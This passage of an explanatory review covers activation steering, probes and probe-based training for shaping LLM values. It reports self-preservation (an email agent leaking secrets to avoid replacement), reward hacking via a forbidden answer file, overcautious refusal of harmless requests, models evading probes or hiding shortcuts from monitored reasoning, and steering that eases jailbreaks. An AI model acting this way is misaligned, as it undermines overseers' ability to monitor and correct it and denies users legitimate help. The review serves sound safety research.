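Mittal and colleagues also tested whether they could steer one value without changing the others. They divided the change in the target value by the average size of the changes in the others, so a selective method would score well above 1. The scores were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. On the two models with negative scores, steering toward a value made the answers follow it less often, even though the vectors overlapped little. The test used only 16 artificial scenarios per value,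 but it is a strong reason not to treat nearly perpendicular vectors as independent controls, since the model's later layers can mix their effects.

### Protecting everything else

Both of these methods protect a list of values that someone has written down. They do nothing for the model's knowledge of pensions or its ability to follow an argument unless someone adds vectors for those too. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to protect whatever the model ordinarily uses. They define the damage from moving an activation **h** to a new position **x** as

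damage = (**x** − **h**)ᵀ Σ (**x** − **h**)

The matrix Σ is computed from the model's activations on reference texts, and it penalizes movement more in directions where those activations are usually large. If one direction has a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, a push of 0.5 has a penalty of 2.25 in the first (9 × 0.5²) and 0.25 in the second (1 × 0.5²). COAST keeps the activation's length unchanged, fixes how closely it must align with the target vector, and searches for the position that does the least damage, as measured by this penalty.

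The researchers tested COAST by steering four models to refuse fewer requests. At the same rate of steering success, it was up to 20% more accurate on general tests than plain vector addition. But a simpler method called Slerp, which rotates the activation toward the target vector without changing its length, did about as well. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 65.95% with Slerp and 65.70% with COAST. On Gemma 2 9B, it was 71.88% with Slerp and 72.17% with COAST. So most of the benefit over plain addition seems to come from preserving the activation's length, and COAST's matrix seems to add little.

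Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy fell as their measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six tests. These correlations support the formula less than they appear to, because the researchers varied the steering strength, and stronger steering would increase almost any measure of damage while lowering accuracy.

### Side effects outside the target

Developers who steer a model toward one value usually test only that value and perhaps general knowledge. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 17 datasets covering harmful requests, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment. The researchers used five methods to steer three models with up to 8 billion weights to be more willing to answer harmful requests, less biased or less prone to hallucination, then tested the models in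 every area they had not targeted.

Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the square root of the average squared change in score across the untargeted datasets. If three scores change by +6, −8 and 0 points, entanglement is √(100/3), or about 5.8 points. A simple average would be −0.7 points because the gain and loss mostly cancel out.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in moral and political judgment and in social behaviour, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most affected area had entanglement above 10%. A developer who tested only reasoning would have missed the main side effects.

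These side effects are also hard to predict. Steering to reduce one kind of hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. Reducing one form of bias could worsen another, as happened when Claude 3 Sonnet was steered with the feature for gender bias awareness. Two methods with the same target could have different side effects in the same model. The benchmark doesn't steer toward Schwartz values, but these results make it unsafe to assume that a security vector tested on one model will have the same side effects on another.

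Siu and colleagues normally rejected vectors that greatly changed the model's answers to ordinary requests. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which, much like ConVA's gate, applies the vector only when the input resembles the cases it is meant for. This usually balanced success and side effects better, but it worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias are too similar to ordinary ones. Career questions might cause the same problem for a gate meant to detect when security is relevant.

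The tests should also include behaviour close to the target. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They separate the requirement that steering change only what it should, known as specificity, into three checks:

- **General specificity:** The model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
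- **Control specificity:** It keeps closely related behaviour that should not change, in this case refusing requests that really are harmful.
- **Robust specificity:** It keeps that related behaviour even when someone writes a prompt designed to break it.

Steering mostly passed the first two checks on models with up to 8 billion weights. It failed the third because the steered models were consistently easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, even when the researchers had included examples of proper refusals while building the vectors. A method can therefore look precise on ordinary prompts and still weaken a safeguard.

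If a vector makes career advice more adventurous, a developer could check whether the model still gets notice periods right, whether it still urges caution when the person has children and no savings, and whether it keeps urging it when the person insists that caution is cowardly. The last check matters most for a developer who wants the advice to hold under pressure, and standard tests of steering rarely include it.

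### Should related values move together?

Schwartz's circle predicts some of the spillover that has so far counted as an error, since neighbouring values tend to go together and opposing ones tend to conflict. A model steered toward security would resemble few real people if it did not also become more traditional and less adventurous.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether value vectors reflect this structure. They used about 26,000 examples covering 20 values, the 19 of the refined theory plus objectivity. With 20 values evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so their vectors should have a cosine of 0.95. Values five steps apart should have a cosine of 0, and opposites −1. The researchers compared this pattern with the actual cosines using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the pairs of values in the same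 order.

In Qwen3.5-9B before instruction training, the correlation was 0.46 for differences in means and 0.51 for a version based on a sparse autoencoder. After instruction training, the correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33. Vectors optimized directly to make the model choose the desired answer steered toward their targets about equally well, but their correlations were close to zero both before and after instruction training. A vector can therefore steer a model toward a value without fitting into anything like the human system of values.

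The researchers then steered toward each value and measured the effect on the other 19. They compared each change with the change expected from the strength of the vector and how easily each value moves. By this measure, the vectors that followed the circle better raised compatible values and lowered opposing ones, but an opposing value could rise and still count as falling if it rose less than expected. The test used a choice between two ready-made answers, so it is unclear how much of the pattern would appear in free-form advice.

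Pan and colleagues agree that related values may belong together, but they want the user to request this explicitly by giving both a positive weight. That makes sense for someone who knows exactly what they want. The person with the job offer may care about paying the rent and not at all about what their parents think, and advice that assumed the two go together would serve them badly. But most people never state a weight for every value, and a zero in the formula tells the software to hold that value's reading still, even if it would normally rise along with the target, which is different from having no opinion. A fuller profile of the user's values would reduce the guesswork.

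A compromise would be to remove only what all the value vectors share. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 vectors before they look for the circle, which should remove much of any general push to be opinionated or to comply. The remaining overlap is more likely to reflect how the values are related. A developer could steer with these vectors, let conformity rise a little with security, and use the full correction only for a value the user has asked to keep fixed. Neither study tested this on written answers.

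## Can readings of a model's internals be used in training?

Steering corrects a model only while the software applies it, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the uncorrected model. Training changes the weights, so the new behaviour needs no extra software, but nobody can switch off the side effects of training. In most fine-tuning, the model learns only from text, as when Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained models on value profiles. Some researchers now also use probes and value vectors during training.

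It isn't always obvious how much of an improvement is in the model's weights. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for retracting or correcting claims it had made up. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making up less, while the other 48 depended on probes that flagged doubtful claims as the model answered.

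### A probe's score in the reward

That work came from Goodfire, the company behind the essay on readable neurons. In November 2026 it published a broader study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). One of its experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

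The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target and told the model not to open a file that contained the exact number. A correct answer earned 1 point on the first attempt and slightly less on later ones, whether or not the model had opened the file.

The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations at the moments when it asked to open a permitted or a forbidden file. Each attempt's reading was the highest one at any token, and the software compared it with the other attempts at the same puzzle:

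new reward = task reward − λ × (reading − group average) / group standard deviation

The study used groups of 32 and a λ of 0.4, which the software lowered when the rewards in a group hardly differed. Here is a made-up group of four at full strength, with an average reading of 2 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Attempt | Task reward | Probe reading | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file, solves at once | 1.0 | 3 | 0.6 |
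| Opens the file, solves on the second try | 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Leaves the file alone, solves on the second try | 0.9 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Leaves the file alone, fails | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The new rewards average 0.7, so training makes only the honest solution more likely. However, opening the file still earns more than failing honestly, so if the model could never solve the puzzle without the file, this penalty would be too weak to stop it from cheating.

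With ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the probe's score in the reward, that share fell to almost zero, and the model eventually solved 96–98% of the puzzles without the file. Using a random direction instead of the probe's made no difference. Discarding the attempts that opened the file, which requires no probe, worked in only one of three runs.

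The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, where a forbidden file contained the best move. Before training, the model opened the file 30% of the time. Ordinary training on the number puzzles raised this to 99%, while training with an internal score lowered it to at most 0.4%.

"Honest" meant only that the model had not opened the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also get a perfect score by learning that pattern. The penalty removed the shortcut the probe was trained to detect but may have left this one. The chess result is better evidence because the pattern doesn't help there.

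### Flattery without flattering examples

A second experiment measured flattery by how often a model changed its answer to a factual question when the user simply told it that it was wrong. OLMo 3 7B became more flattering during DPO, although a judge model flagged flattery in fewer than 1% of the training examples. The preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller, far less flattering one. OLMo may therefore have learned the difference between the two models, which isn't visible in any single example.

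Here the researchers penalized the model for relying on flattery, not for representing it. For each answer, they multiplied the reading along a flattery vector by how much the model's preference for the answer would change if that reading rose by one. The penalty was proportional to the square of this product. If the reading is 0.5 and the preference rises by 0.4 per unit, the product is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. If the preference stops depending on flattery, the penalty falls to zero even though the reading is still 0.5. The model can then still recognize that an answer flatters the user without preferring it for that reason.

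With this penalty, flattery stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of its gains on six general benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Filtering the examples did little better than training more gently, which reduced flattery only by giving up some of the gains. These results are Goodfire's best evidence that internal readings can do something that editing the training text can't. But the questions had correct answers, so giving way was usually a mistake, which isn't true of career advice.

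All the models in these two experiments have between 7 and 32 billion weights. Booth wrote in TIME (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*) that the models Goodfire tested were roughly 1/300 the size of frontier systems.

### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait, the method counterintuitively adds that trait's vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

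Suppose fitting the training texts requires a reading of 3 along the direction for malice, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produced the full 3. If the software adds 2 during training, the weights need to supply only 1, and the reading is 1 once the software stops. If it adds 4, the reading is too high, so training changes the weights to lower it.

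In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers, with and without adding the malice vector during training. A judge scored the model trained without the vector 91.7 out of 100 for malice, and the model trained with it 33.3. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection. The researchers also confirmed that the malice vector reversed training's usual push toward malice. Blocking that reversal weakened the protection but didn't remove it, so the simple explanation above is incomplete.

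To test whether the security vector also blocked harmless learning, the researchers rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a habit the model should still pick up. The model wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals when trained without the vector, but only 50.8% when trained with it. Stronger vectors blocked malice almost completely, but they blocked the capitals too. If a company fine-tuned a model on its advisers' correspondence and used a security vector to keep out their caution, the model might also learn less about pensions.

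General knowledge declines much less. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the researchers varied the steering strength for flattery or hallucination in three models. Even the strongest setting only partly suppressed the traits, leaving flattery at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. Steering also changed refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the hallucination vector reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 61% to 22%, while the flattery vector raised it from 8% to 12%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the large drop may have occurred mostly because the vector undid damage from the fine-tuning data.

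*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a similar method that needs no access to activations. It adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out after training. When Grant and colleagues set both methods to interfere about equally with learning capitals, the prompts reduced malice to 31.6, about as well as the vector. The vector was much better at removing malice that a model had already learned. In Goodfire's flattery test, inoculation prompts did little, while preventative steering had some success.

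### Training a model to escape its detector

A probe measures behaviour only indirectly, so training that lowers its reading may reduce the behaviour, or may just change the model so that the probe no longer detects it. Something similar happened when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned its shortcuts less but kept using them. Critics call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique", and the forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* applies the warning to Goodfire.

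Losing a probe matters most if it was the last independent check. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still inspect its reasoning, and those who train on its reasoning can still inspect its activations. After training on the activations, there may be nothing left to inspect. The post argues that all training optimizes a stand-in for what developers want, and that only experiments can show which stand-ins are safe. A reply adds that there are many ways to check activations, so a method that defeats one probe might not defeat an activation oracle.

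Fel and colleagues agree that models can escape a probe, but argue that the concept usually remains readable, especially if training treats the probe's score as a fixed number attached to each attempt. In the puzzle experiment, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 87–90% after training of this kind. It fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when training could also adjust the weights directly to lower the score. In both cases, a newly trained probe was 97–98% accurate.

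For these checks, the researchers ran the untrained model's attempts through the trained model and tested whether a probe could still tell forbidden requests from permitted ones. The results show that the trained model still represents the difference, but not that a probe would catch a new kind of cheating by that model. Training a new probe requires labelled examples of whatever it should catch.

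A working probe also doesn't guarantee good answers. In another experiment, Goodfire trained Mistral 7B with an internal score for harmfulness as the only reward. The model soon gave almost no harmful answers, and the original probe kept working. But after 400 updates, the model moralized at length in response to harmful requests, and it answered only 40% of a set of harmless requests, down from 98%.

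Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had less success in an independent study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding, medical advice and short biographies, running each experiment ten times. With a simple probe penalty, most coding runs still ended in cheating, and the penalty reduced neither flattery in the medical advice nor invented facts in the biographies. After they improved the design, flattery fell by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without any reward for it, but invented facts fell by only 9 points.

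High accuracy before training did not make a probe reliable during training. Simulated detectors that made mistakes at random worked better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes leave no pattern for a model to learn. However, a summary on FAR.AI's page for the researcher Mohammad Taufeeque reports that a detector penalty can suppress evasion when training also strongly limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

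Differences between the tasks may partly explain why Goodfire's puzzle result differs from the coding result. In Goodfire's puzzles, the model had an easy way to earn full reward without the file. The coding problems were hard, and the model solved only about 20% of them at the start. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, fewer runs ended in cheating, even without a detector. A probe penalty may therefore work best when the model can already produce the good behaviour. Giving more weight to security in career advice probably meets that condition, since models do it readily when asked.

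Fel and colleagues consider it an open question whether probes will stay useful in longer training and on frontier models. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University who was not an author, told TIME that the work "could be a breakthrough" but that its use depends partly on whether the gains justify the effort of finding and interpreting the internal patterns.

### Teaching the reasons first

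Better training text might achieve some of the same aims without the risk of making a probe unreliable. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on invented documents, such as memos and blog posts, that discuss its intended values and the reasons for them. Fine-tuning then shows it examples of the intended behaviour.

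To demonstrate the effect, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The documents had determined which value each copy learned from the same examples.

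In the main test, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could do something harmful to prevent this, such as leaking company secrets. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced harmful actions from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, without midtraining, reduced them to 14% and 48%, respectively. For Qwen3-32B, midtraining's advantage was therefore only 7 percentage points, and it nearly disappeared with much more fine-tuning data. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* notes that the study covered only one kind of misalignment and did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

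Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that values taught through midtraining can be fragile. They midtrained a model on a charter of fair-trade rules, then fine-tuned it on shipping decisions where following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In a different model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points when fine-tuning used examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

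No study has compared midtraining with probe-based rewards, but the two seem to suit different problems. Documents can explain why security matters to someone with a mortgage and when other values should take priority over it, which a single probe score can't convey. Internal readings are more useful when the training text contains something that people can't detect by reading it, as in the flattery experiment.

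Midtraining also leaves probes out of the training signal, so developers can keep them as a separate check. They might need one because asking models about their values doesn't always reveal how they behave. The fair-trade model that followed the charter and the one that usually chose profit endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation.

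## Do these tools work better than a good prompt?

Probes, value vectors and fine-tuning take more effort than writing a prompt, so a developer has little reason to use them for career advice unless they work better than a well-written prompt. Most direct comparisons use small open models. Prompting clearly outperformed the other methods in the largest early comparison, but newer methods have since matched it on the same test. In the most relevant test on human values, combining a prompt with another tool worked best.

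### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of steering Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers took 500 concepts for each test from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it. For contrast, the researchers collected 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

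A language model also wrote a steering prompt for each concept. When *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reproduced this step, the prompts averaged 93 tokens, so the competing prompt was a short paragraph, much longer than a sentence like "You value security".

A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. AxBench combines the three with a harmonic mean:

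score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a vector that puts the bridge into every sentence but ignores the instruction gets no credit. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions per concept, then tested the best strength on five other instructions.

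They also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, using AUROC. These are averages over both models:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

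AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, the best of the steering methods, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely. A related method, LoReFT, trains larger edits to the activations and scored 0.741, but AxBench counts it as fine-tuning rather than steering.

Prompting's lead was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while difference in means scored 0.24 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a model that follows instructions better should be easier to steer with a prompt.

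Difference in means and probes scored only about 0.01 higher at detecting concepts than prompting, which here meant asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept was present. A classifier that just counts words did almost as well. Most of these concepts can evidently be identified by their vocabulary, unlike the values in a piece of advice.

Better detection didn't lead to better steering. Using the training data to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

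### Better features and better vectors

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the feature labels tend to describe single words rather than broader ideas, which probably lowered the autoencoders' score. *Steering LLMs?* tested this in May 2026 with posts from Stack Exchange forums, whose writers had tagged them with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, the researchers looked for features that were active in posts with the tag and inactive in others. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each.

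On several forums, these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score for Gemma-2-9B, about 0.6. The original features had scored below 0.2. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and stayed ahead. The researchers couldn't get the approach to work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found that AxBench's judge gave some doubtful scores. When asked for the history of Walt Disney, a model steered toward ornithology described him as a plain-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this answer zero on whether it included the concept of ornithology.

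Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a prompt does to the activations and trained a vector to do the same. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. Their method therefore learns where to push:

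push at a token = α × max(0, **w** · **h** + b) × **v**

Suppose **w** is (1, 2) and b is −0.5. An activation of (0.2, −0.1) gives 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the software adds nothing. An activation of (0.5, 0.4) gives 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the software adds 0.8α**v**, where α is the steering strength. Training adjusts **w**, b and **v** until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The table shows AxBench scores for layer 20, where "imitation" means training on the prompted activations.

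| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Imitation, same push at every token, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Imitation, same push at every token, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitation, push varies by token, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The full method beat the prompts it had learned from because its answers included the concept more fully, but on the smaller model those answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Most of its improvement over difference in means came from imitating the prompt and steering every layer. Varying the steering strength from token to token added less than 0.1.

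Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models toward traits such as flattery. At the same level of coherence, the method expressed the traits about as well as prompting on two Llama models and better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 83.9 out of 100 and prompting scored 71.6. Prompting worked better for formatting instructions on Gemma-2-9B, which followed 86% of them with a prompt and at most 72% with steering alone. Combining the two raised this to 93% and also helped on the other three models, usually with a small loss of coherence.

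These results show that a few trained vectors can reproduce most of a good prompt's effect without its text. They are weak evidence against prompting, though, because the method needs a prompt that already works.

Tuning can also change the ranking. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) for LoRA and reached 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B. On the same model, AxBench had reported about 0.64 for LoRA and at most 0.73 for prompting. A fair comparison would put as much effort into improving the prompts.

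### A test with real people's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested something much closer to the question about the job offer. They picked 152 profiles, as different from each other as possible, from 959 people in the United States who had filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict, and the researchers kept 132 for the final test. For each method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of these dilemmas once per profile, giving 20,064 answers.

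Someone can care deeply about a value that has nothing to do with the question, so the software first chooses which values to target:

score = importance to the user × relevance to the question

Importance is measured from the user's own average, and relevance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the person with the job offer has an importance of 1.2 for personal security, 0.4 for self-direction, −0.9 for stimulation and 1.5 for tradition. If the relevance values are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, multiplying each pair gives scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.45 and 0. The software targets security and self-direction, and ignores tradition because its relevance is 0.

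The targeted prompt defines these two values and asks for advice consistent with them. It also lists up to two relevant values that matter less to the user, in this case stimulation. Steering adds the vectors for the same two target values. LoRA-DPO combines two small sets of added weights, each trained on pairs of answers for one value.

The main measure was the rank correlation between the relevant values in the answer and those in the user's profile. GPT-4o also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the reasons supported the recommendation.

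| Method | Match with the user's values | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA-DPO | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| LoRA-DPO and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

When each method was used alone, the targeted prompt did slightly better than steering and about as well as LoRA-DPO, and it produced the best reasoning of the three. Knowing someone's demographics barely helped. Combining the prompt with either steering or LoRA-DPO clearly beat the prompt alone but made the reasoning worse, especially with steering.

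This loss was smaller in human ratings than in GPT-4o's. The 52 participants who rated a sample of the answers gave the base model an average of 4.10 and LoRA-DPO with the prompt 3.88, a drop of 0.22. GPT-4o's ratings of the same conditions dropped by 0.56. The participants saw no answers produced with activation steering, so the lowest score in the table hasn't been checked against human ratings. They also agreed with each other only slightly.

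In a separate study, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values. The targeted prompt raised their ratings of the target values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a 6-point scale and did not change their ratings of other values. A gain that looks large in the correlations can therefore be barely noticeable to readers.

The tests may also favour the trained methods. Each pair of conflicting values had about a dozen dilemmas. The researchers used ten to produce the vectors and LoRA weights, another to tune the steering strength, and one for the final test. Unlike the model with only a prompt, steering and LoRA-DPO had therefore learned from dilemmas very similar to the test questions. They could add less on questions from real users.

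The gain over prompting alone was also smaller on Qwen3-8B, where the targeted prompt by itself gave a match score of 0.541. Adding steering raised the match to 0.543 but lowered the reasoning score from 3.49 to 2.74, while adding LoRA-DPO raised the match to 0.593. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tuned steering less carefully for Qwen, but they suggest that the model may already follow instructions so well that the other tools add little. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where only prompting was possible, the targeted prompt raised the match from 0.064 to 0.354.

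### Power and achievement

The answers matched some users much better than others. The table groups users by the value they rank highest.

| User's highest value | Base model | Targeted prompt | Steering and prompt | LoRA-DPO and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over people | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Personal security | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
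| Tradition | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Protecting nature | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that power and achievement are the hardest values to steer toward, and suspect that training has made models cautious and considerate by default. ConVA, Jin and colleagues' probe-based steering method, also had a lower success rate for power, as did the methods they compared it with.

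Part of the gap existed before any steering. Users who put power first started from a worse match than those who put nature first, although the best method improved their match more (0.45 versus 0.37). Users who put achievement first also started from a poor match, and they gained only 0.32. Even after personalization, ambitious users get advice that fits their priorities less well, as do users who put personal security first, the value at stake in the job question.

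Reasoning scores were also lower when both targets were values that serve the self, averaging 2.78 with steering and the prompt together. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o marks down the values as well as the logic, because there is a smaller gap of 0.18 with prompting alone.

### Why the studies disagree

ConVA took its vectors from probes and beat every method in its tests, including a prompt. Probe vectors came almost last in AxBench. The length of the vectors can't be the reason, because AxBench gave most of its vectors the same length and then searched for the best strength. The experiments differ in at least five other ways:

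| | AxBench | ConVA | Has anyone tested the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Narrow concepts, often tied to words | Ten broad values | Partly, with other vectors |
| Contrasting texts | Unrelated answers by a different model | The same scene with the opposite choice | Yes, within ConVA |
| Layers | One | Every layer where the probe is accurate | Yes, but not with AxBench's probes |
| Strength | One setting per concept | Calculated for each token | Not for AxBench's probes |
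| Competing prompt | A paragraph for each concept | A short role-play instruction | Not for ConVA |

The best evidence on the choice of target comes from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*. Their benchmark, SteerEval, asks for the same trait at three levels of detail. In one example, the broad target is autonomy, which is close to Schwartz's self-direction. The next level asks the model to express autonomy by stressing the person's own choices, and the narrowest requires the word "self-authored". These are the average scores for personality traits on Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 4:

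| Target | Difference in means | Prompt | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | 3.10 | 2.99 | 3.10 |
| A way of expressing it | 3.10 | 3.21 | 3.27 |
| A specific word or phrase | 0.05 | 3.17 | 3.47 |

On one model, difference in means matched prompting on broad traits but failed completely on specific words. On the other two models, it roughly matched the plain prompt on broad traits but not the prompt with examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that this difference between broad and specific targets partly explains why prompting wins on AxBench, whose concepts are often narrow. The difference also fits ConVA's success with broad values, though SteerEval didn't include probe vectors.

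AxBench also tests something different from giving advice. In *Steering LLMs?*, a model steered toward alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly, and the judge gave this answer 1.5 out of 2. A model can score well in AxBench by inserting a concept where it doesn't belong, but in advice, a value such as security has to change how the model weighs the facts in the question.

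The contrasting texts could explain why the probes did so badly. AxBench's positive examples came from GPT-4o-mini and its ordinary negative ones from Gemma, so a probe could partly succeed by telling the two models' text apart. Adding that probe's direction would then push Gemma toward GPT-4o-mini's style. This explanation is untested for AxBench, but Jin and colleagues found that their own matched pairs steered better than unmatched examples for all ten values.

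Steering several layers helped in both ConVA and the imitation experiments. It is harder to tell whether calculating the strength for each token helps. This was an essential part of ConVA, but it added little when Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to imitate prompts, and they used a different formula. None of these studies tried ConVA's formula on AxBench's probe vectors.

Prompt quality can explain why a probe vector appears to beat prompting, though not why the vector works. In the value-profile study, naming only the relevant values instead of all 19 improved the match by 0.08. In a smaller comparison, leaving out the values that the model should give less weight lowered the match from 0.363 to 0.295. Each change made more difference than choosing between the targeted prompt and steering. The role-play instruction in ConVA didn't name the values relevant to the question or those to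 give less weight, so ConVA's lead over prompting might shrink against a better prompt.

### What each tool requires

The tools differ more in the access they require than in what they cost.

| Tool | Access to the model | Examples | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text only | None | Extra tokens in each conversation |
| Probe | Read activations | About 100 matched pairs per value | Very little |
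| Value vector | Read and change activations | About 100 to 140 pairs per value | Little, plus a search for layers and strength |
| Imitation of a prompt | Read and change activations, with training | A prompt that works, and 72 to about 1,000 answers | A training run for each target |
| Autoencoder feature | Read and change activations | Labelled texts to identify the feature | Training the autoencoder, unless one exists |
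| LoRA-DPO | Train and load added weights | About 137 pairs of full answers per value | A training run for each value |

Examples are cheap because language models can write them. The examples in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 each, or under half a cent for the 72 positive examples of a concept. Poole and Jahanbakhsh estimate that their experiments cost about $900 and took 24 hours of GPU time. Relabelling autoencoder features took no more than a day on a single server for most forums, and a consumer graphics card was enough for some.

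A student with an open 8-billion-weight model could therefore use any of these tools, while a large company that buys access to a closed model may be limited to prompts. The company that runs the closed model can use all of them, and could offer its customers a steering setting without releasing the weights. However, trained autoencoders exist for only some models, and Wu and colleagues chose Gemma partly because it had them.

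Personalized advice also requires a profile of the user's values, even when the model is only prompted. Either the user answers a questionnaire or a company infers the profile from the user's behaviour. Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat such profiles as sensitive data and warn that advice matched to someone's values may be more persuasive. A recruiter for the start-up could use the same profile to make the risky job sound secure.

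### What the benchmarks leave out

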